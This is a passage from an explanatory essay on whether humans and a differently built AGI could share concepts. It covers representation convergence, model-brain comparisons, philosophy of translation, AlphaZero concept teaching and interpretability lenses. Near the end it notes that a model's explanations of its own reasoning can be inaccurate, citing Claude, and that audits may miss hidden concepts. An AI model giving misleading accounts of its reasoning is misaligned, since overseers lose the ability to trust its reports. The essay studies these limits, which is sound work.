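where P is probability. Suppose that thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.01% of moments, and the PMI would be log 1 = 0. If they actually coincide in 0.5% of moments, the ratio is 50 and the PMI is about 3.9. A model could learn this from video or from books, so the two models could end up with the same similarity between thunder and lightning.

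That works only if both sources contain the information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour, so different sensors may not lead to identical representations. The gaps that Xu and colleagues found in language models' knowledge of bodies are a similar problem. The argument about tasks also assumes that models face the same tasks. A machine that traded shares and a machine that nursed patients might both be very capable yet need different concepts.

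### Corrections for chance

In the most damaging test of the hypothesis, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that making networks bigger can raise their similarity scores even if their representations have nothing more in common. A wide layer represents each item as a long list of numbers, which creates many chances for accidental correlations when the number of items is limited. Deeper networks can also score higher by chance when researchers report only the best match between any layer of one and any layer of the other. If each network has 30 layers, that score is the best of 900 comparisons.

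Shuffling solves both problems. Researchers mix up which item in one model goes with which item in the other, which destroys any real correspondence, and then repeat the whole analysis many times to see what scores chance produces. One simple correction is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

If a measure gives 0.40 but shuffled data give 0.35, correcting for chance reduces the score to 0.08. A measure with a much lower raw score can have a higher corrected one. With 1,000 items, two unrelated lists of ten neighbours share about 1% of their entries, so a neighbour score of 0.16 falls only to about 0.15.

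Something like this happened in the real data. After the correction, the models' representations showed little convergence in overall structure, but different models still placed the same items close together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only on the neighbour measure. Muttenthaler's vision models fit the same pattern. Before training on human judgments, models with different objectives had representations with quite different overall structures, although most could tell one kind of thing from another.

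So there is reasonable evidence for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which capable models all represent a spaniel as similar to a terrier but may differ in how they relate dogs to fish, tools or weather. The stronger version, in which they represent the relations among all things in the same way, now has much less support.

Other criticisms are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that representations can align but objects that reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. This is a fair complaint about the wording, though models could still converge on the same estimates of which things tend to occur together.

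*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more serious difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in a network responds to cows and to the green fields where they usually stand. It might represent cows, fields, or "cow or field". A second network trained on similar photographs may respond in the same way, and the two would then match perfectly without showing which of these the state represents. Testing both on a picture of a cow on a beach could help, because it shows a cow without a field. But a similarity score alone can't establish that two models have the same concept, let alone that the concept is correct.

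### Comparing models with brains

Huh and colleagues also cite evidence that networks resemble brains, of which there is now a good deal. Du and colleagues compared their models' dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. As a standard, they used dimensions derived from people's odd-one-out choices. In an RSA comparison, Gemini did about 85% as well as this standard and ChatGPT-3.5 about 60%. When the researchers instead fitted a separate weighted combination of the dimensions to each small part of the brain, ChatGPT-3.5 reached 90% of the standard. Fitting can correct for a model giving the wrong weight to a dimension, whereas in RSA the wrong weight lowers the model's score.

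Models trained only on text can match activity in visual parts of the brain surprisingly well. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concepts learned by predicting text align with patterns of brain activity. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* presents evidence that a language model's representation of a caption resembles the brain's response to the picture. Part of the reason may be that a picture of a dog on a beach and its caption have the same subject. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that if the Platonic hypothesis is right and brains share the ideal representation it proposes, changes that improve models should also make them more like brains.

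In vision, that prediction now looks doubtful. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that as networks became more accurate, they at first grew more similar to the vision of primates (monkeys, apes and people). On three benchmarks, that similarity has since levelled off, or in some cases fallen, as accuracy has reached or passed the human level. The researchers suggest that the newest networks may use visual strategies that primates don't.

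In earlier work, *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a model's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it matched people's similarity judgments, while its training data and objective mattered much more. These findings are compatible with Huh's, because models can become more like one another without becoming more like us if they all learn the same shortcuts from the same kinds of photographs.

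Disputes about comparing models with brains are often about how close a match should be. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a machine should not only behave like a person, as Alan Turing's original test required, but also have internal representations that match a brain's as closely as brains match each other. Suppose that one person's brain activity predicts another's with a correlation of 0.6. A model that predicts people's brain activity with a correlation of 0.45 would fail, while one that reached 0.6 would pass if its behaviour also matched.

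This standard is better than a score alone, since 0.45 would be excellent if people matched one another at only 0.46. It also doesn't require a model to resemble one person more closely than other people do. But noisy recordings make the test easier to pass. If a scanner is so noisy that two people's scans correlate at 0.2, many quite different models could reach the limit. A model that passes with photographs of objects might also still not match a brain that is planning a holiday or deciding whether to forgive someone.

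### From similar concepts to similar minds

If a future AGI passed every test of this kind, with scores corrected for chance and as high as those from comparing people with each other, we could conclude that it divides the tested things into much the same categories as we do. We could then predict which new animals it would group together, and we would have less reason to worry that its "animal" category included cages.

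Shared categories would reveal much less about how a machine reasons. A table of similarities gives fire and smoke the same score in either order, so it can't record that fire causes smoke and not the reverse. Someone who believed that smoke caused fires could have the same table as a firefighter but would make bad decisions in a burning house. To test causal beliefs, researchers would have to ask the model what happens if someone removes the smoke, or change its representation of the fire and see how its predictions change.

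Similarity reveals even less about values. Suppose one dimension records how much a mind wants something to happen, with a rescue at +1 and a murder at −1. The product of the two values is −1, so this dimension makes the two events less similar. A second mind that wants the opposite has the rescue at −1 and the murder at +1, and the product is still −1. Reversing the sign for every event leaves all the similarities unchanged, so the two minds would get a perfect RSA score.

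People can also have the same concepts and opposite aims. A cook and a poisoner who can both identify mushrooms would sort them into the same edible and deadly kinds, so we couldn't use an odd-one-out test to find out which one was the poisoner. We would learn more about their aims from which mushrooms each chose to put in a soup for other people.

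## Whether people and a differently built AGI could understand one another

A person and an AGI could sort objects in exactly the same way and still make little sense of each other. Understanding another mind can mean predicting what it will do or translating its concepts into one's own. People also say that someone "understands" them when they mean that the person cares about the same things. Long before anyone tried to build an AGI, philosophers were arguing about how different two minds can be and still understand each other.

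### A bat, a lion and an untranslatable language

A bat finds its way by shrieking and listening to the echoes. We can learn how its sonar works and imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day, but Nagel (1974) argues in *What is it like to be a bat?* that such imagining tells us only what it would be like for one of us to live as a bat does. He holds that an organism is conscious if there is "something it is like to be that organism", and that experience probably takes countless forms that we can't imagine.

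Nagel's argument allows that beings with enormously different experiences could still share a lot of knowledge. He thought a Martian with no notion of sight could understand a rainbow as a physical event, though it would never grasp the place of rainbows in human life. Similarly, an AGI without human senses could agree with engineers about why a bridge will stand. The argument applies only to beings that have experiences. If an AGI has none, it has no inner point of view that we could fail to grasp, although its concepts might still be hard to follow.

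Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this remark, he describes travellers who have mastered a strange country's language but still can't understand its people. On a common reading, words such as "promise" and "mourn" get their meaning from the activities around them, which belong to a shared "form of life". The philosopher Peter Hacker points out that the phrase occurs only three times in the book, so a large body of interpretation depends on a few lines. Maden (2026), in *Wittgenstein*, applies the idea to messages from aliens, which we might never be able to interpret if the senders' lives were different enough from ours.

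A language model is almost the reverse of Wittgenstein's lion, since it has our words but no experience of needs such as hunger. It can use the word "promise" correctly, but it loses no friends if it breaks one. On Wittgenstein's view, much smaller differences can prevent understanding than on Nagel's, since even another country's customs can be enough. But Wittgenstein's view also makes understanding a matter of degree. Travellers can learn a country's customs by living there, and an AGI that worked with people for years and had to live with the results of its commitments would share more of our form of life than a chatbot does.

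Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, denied that understanding could fail completely. He held that speakers of two languages share a scheme of concepts if one language can be translated into the other. A completely alien scheme would therefore be a language that was largely true but impossible to translate. Davidson argued that we can't make sense of such a language, because our grasp of what makes a sentence true depends on our being able to translate it. If nobody could translate any of a creature's noises, we would have no evidence that they were a language.

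Partial failure is more common, and Davidson illustrated it with two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in where the smaller mast stands. A friend sees a ketch go by and calls it a handsome yawl. He may have misjudged where the mast stands, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he describes the mast correctly, the second explanation is better. But we can conclude this only by assuming that he is right about most other things, such as the sea and the number of masts. Davidson therefore allows any number of local differences, provided that the speakers agree about most other things.

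Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not translate a physics textbook, and one who reasoned like Davidson would wrongly conclude that physics was not a language. We might be in the same position with a more capable mind. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) also objects that Davidson equivocates when he argues that there are no alternative conceptual schemes because there are no untranslatable languages.

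Nagel's objection is good, because what can be translated depends on who is translating. But it doesn't show that a mind could be completely alien to us. The nine-year-olds could still follow the physicists' conversations about lunch and see that the physicists' bridges stayed up. Similarly, an AGI that acted successfully in our world would almost certainly have some concepts we could recognise, but we might be unable to follow its best ideas.

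### Concepts that the world supplies

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth offers a physical reason to expect different minds to share concepts. In his sense, an abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps whatever matters to things far away from it and drops the rest. The air in a balloon contains an enormous number of molecules. Someone who wants to know whether the balloon will push a door open needs its pressure, but the path of each molecule is useless to them, because collisions quickly scramble that information. If X is the full state of the system and Y is something far away, a summary f(X) loses nothing relevant when

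P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis (2021) holds that most physical systems have summaries much smaller than the systems themselves, that everyday human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same ones. For example, a learner that tracked every molecule in a gas would run out of memory, and one that ignored pressure would make bad predictions.

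With David Lorell, Wentworth later proved that learners must share certain concepts under certain conditions. Suppose that someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. Either batch reveals the bias quite accurately. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, the typical error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

Suppose another learner has a concept C that fully explains why the two batches resemble each other, so that anyone who knows C learns nothing more about the afternoon's flips from the morning's. In the ideal case, where each batch reveals the bias exactly, C must determine the bias. Otherwise, the morning's flips would reveal something new about the bias, and therefore about the afternoon's flips.

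The proof assumes that both learners make the same predictions about the flips. It also guarantees only that C contains the information, possibly along with a great deal else, so one learner's simple idea might be buried inside another's complicated one. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes a related claim about neural networks, and the evidence is strongest for agreement about which items are close neighbours.

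A more basic objection is that many concepts depend on the learner. A weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want, so botany alone wouldn't reveal which plants are weeds. "Rude", "sacred" and "bargain" are similar. Wentworth's defenders can reply that gardeners are part of the world too. The plants they pull up in one garden help predict which they will pull up in the next, so a learner that watches gardeners should learn what a weed is. This is a good reply about knowledge, but a machine that could identify every weed might still not mind them.

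### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, though AlphaZero and human players had the same board, rules and goal.

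Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with one that its search had rated as worse. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity at the same step of the two continuations, they looked for a list of numbers v, most of them zero, such that

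v·z⁺ > v·z⁻

at every step. Suppose that the activity is (3, 1, 2) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 4) in the worse one. Then v = (1, 0, 0) passes, because 3 is greater than 1, while (0, 0, 1) fails. (For things that AlphaZero was avoiding, they reversed the inequality.) Many candidates would pass a single comparison, so the researchers used several worse lines for each position. They chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, in the hope of finding ideas that it had learned late.

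They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which picked the same move as the later version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It learned much faster from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games, so the examples contained something more specific than generally good chess. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

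To test for novelty, the researchers identified the basic patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could reconstruct it more accurately than an equal number of human ones, however many were used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. One weakness of the test is that the researchers analyzed the human games using AlphaZero's own network. Grandmasters might also know ideas that rarely appear in their games.

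In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, let a black pawn chase it away by advancing to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which later makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen, even though the detour seems to waste time. White is better with the pawn on h6 but lost without it. AlphaZero's way of combining these ideas was new, although players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens.

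The four grandmasters had all held world titles. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
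| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises only about 5% of the time. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, since the reported counts give at least 0.32, but the gain is probably still not pure luck.

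It's less clear what caused the grandmasters' improvement. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The new puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and describe the result as a proof of concept. A larger trial with a comparison group could show whether the players had learned particular concepts, as the AI pupil apparently had.

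If the chess players did learn the machine's concepts, then people can learn such concepts without first translating them into words. The researchers found some of the concepts hard to describe without oversimplifying them, but the players could study examples and try the moves. This supports Davidson's optimism, since the players and the machine shared a board and so had plenty to agree about. But the players were among the best alive, and they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. An AGI's new idea about economics would also be much harder to test than a chess move.

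### What a language model can put into words

A language model can describe its ideas, unlike AlphaZero, but it may have many that it doesn't mention. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. If h is the list of numbers that carries the model's activity at a given layer, they calculated

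J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(middle layer)

over a thousand prompts. In other words, they worked out how a tiny change in the middle of the network would affect what the model says, now or later in the text. Averaging over many prompts separates a general readiness to say "lemon" from the role that lemons play in one particular sentence. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens, gives a direction in the model's activity for every token in its vocabulary. The model's activity at any moment contains only a few of these directions strongly, typically no more than 25, and the researchers call the set of such combinations the J-space.

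When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, the lens showed "orange", although the model wrote only about the painting. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". The J-space also affects what the model reports. Asked to think of a sport, the model chose soccer, but when the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, it answered "Rugby".

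The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. For a typical concept, only 6–7% of the variation in its representation lay inside the J-space. When the researchers swapped that part for the corresponding part of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger part outside the J-space did this in only 5% of trials. So most of a concept's representation contributes almost nothing to the model's ability to name it.

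The unspoken part is still useful. In one test, the model correctly supplied an adjective where a passage needed one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question was about parts of speech. People also put adjectives in the right place without thinking of the word "adjective", so this part of the network needn't be alien. Much of it may be routine processing, and accounting for 93% of the variation doesn't mean it carries 93% of the meaning.

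But the lens would be a poor way to find an alien concept. It describes activity mostly with single tokens from the model's vocabulary, although Gurnee and colleagues also have extensions for longer phrases. A concept like AlphaZero's would presumably show up as loosely related words, or not at all. An auditor who read only those words could find nothing worrying because they had missed the important concept.

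Finding every concept the model can report would also not show whether it has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. They borrowed the idea of a workspace from a theory of how the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Two of that theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues revised their report partly in response to Dehaene and Naccache's questions.

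### Which people?

Putting a machine's concepts into human terms also depends on which people's terms are used. In "Which Humans?" (2023), Mohammad Atari and his colleagues compared GPT's answers to psychological questions with those of people around the world. The model most resembled people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. People from societies culturally further from these tended to resemble the model less (a correlation of −0.70).

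These differences affect even simple judgments of similarity. When asked which two of a panda, a monkey and a banana go together, Americans tend to choose the two animals, while Chinese people more often choose the monkey and the banana because monkeys eat bananas. The same model could therefore seem humanlike or strange on an odd-one-out test, depending on where the people it is compared with come from.

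Later studies suggest that a model can express more than one picture of the world. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues found that several GPT models expressed values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's values in 71–81% of cases. In 2025 Jackson Lu and colleagues reported that GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, gave more "holistic" answers in Chinese than in English, such as pairing things by their relationships.

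So the skew is partly a default that users can change. But they have to ask for another culture's picture, and a country name is only a rough guide to what a particular person there thinks. Pooling everyone's judgments would cause a different problem. If 60% of people pair the monkey with the panda and 40% pair it with the banana, a model that always gives the majority's answer will disagree with the other 40%.

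### When people become more like the machines

The gap between people and AI can also narrow because people change. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, 118 people from India and the United States wrote about subjects such as food and festivals, some with an AI model suggesting how to finish their sentences. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. When Indians wrote about their favourite food or holiday, the model might suggest pizza or Christmas.

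Ideas can converge too. In another 2025 paper, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed earlier brainstorming experiments and found that people who used ChatGPT produced a narrower range of ideas. In one task, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and several ChatGPT users independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Each may have been pleased with the idea, because the loss of variety is visible only across many people's answers.

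Using a different model might not help much. For their 2025 paper "Artificial Hivemind", Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. Most answers were versions of time as a river or a weaver.

These studies mostly measure what people produce while using AI, which is weaker evidence that their own thinking has changed. AI ideas also don't always reduce variety. In an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, more than 800 people saw a mixture of earlier ideas before offering their own. Showing them many AI ideas made the group's ideas more diverse, though individual ideas were no more creative. An AI that offers examples and leaves the writing to people may have a different effect from one that finishes their sentences.

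If the convergence lasts, it will make it harder to measure how closely a machine's picture of the world matches ours. Suppose a model and a group of people agree on 60% of judgments one year and 70% the next. The model may have learned from the people, or they may have learned from it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing the new model against the older human answers, if they collect enough of those answers from enough cultures before AI use becomes universal.

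### Predicting, translating and caring

People and AIs can predict some of each other's behavior without understanding much of each other's concepts. A beginner who can't predict any of AlphaZero's moves can still be sure of losing to it, because knowing an opponent's goal and strength is enough to predict the result. Centaur could often predict people's choices without information about the task they were doing. Such predictions can fail when the goal or the task changes.

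An AGI trained on human writing would probably understand us much more easily than we would understand it. It could read millions of accounts of grief or boredom, while we would have only its behaviour, its own explanations and whatever researchers could extract from its network. Its explanations might be misleading even if it had no wish to deceive, as when Claude described carrying the 1 in a sum that it had done another way. A good translation should therefore not only sound familiar but also let people predict what the AGI will do in a new case, which is how Schut and colleagues tested their grandmasters.

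Two minds can share concepts and still have different aims, as the cook and the poisoner do. Minds with few concepts in common can also care about the same things, as a dog and its owner care about each other's company.

Caring about the same things can make up for some failures of translation. A patient can trust a surgeon without understanding the operation if both want the patient to recover. But that trust also depends on other surgeons, who can understand the operation and would notice if something was wrong. If only other AGIs could follow an AGI's reasoning, people would have to decide whether to trust those AGIs too.
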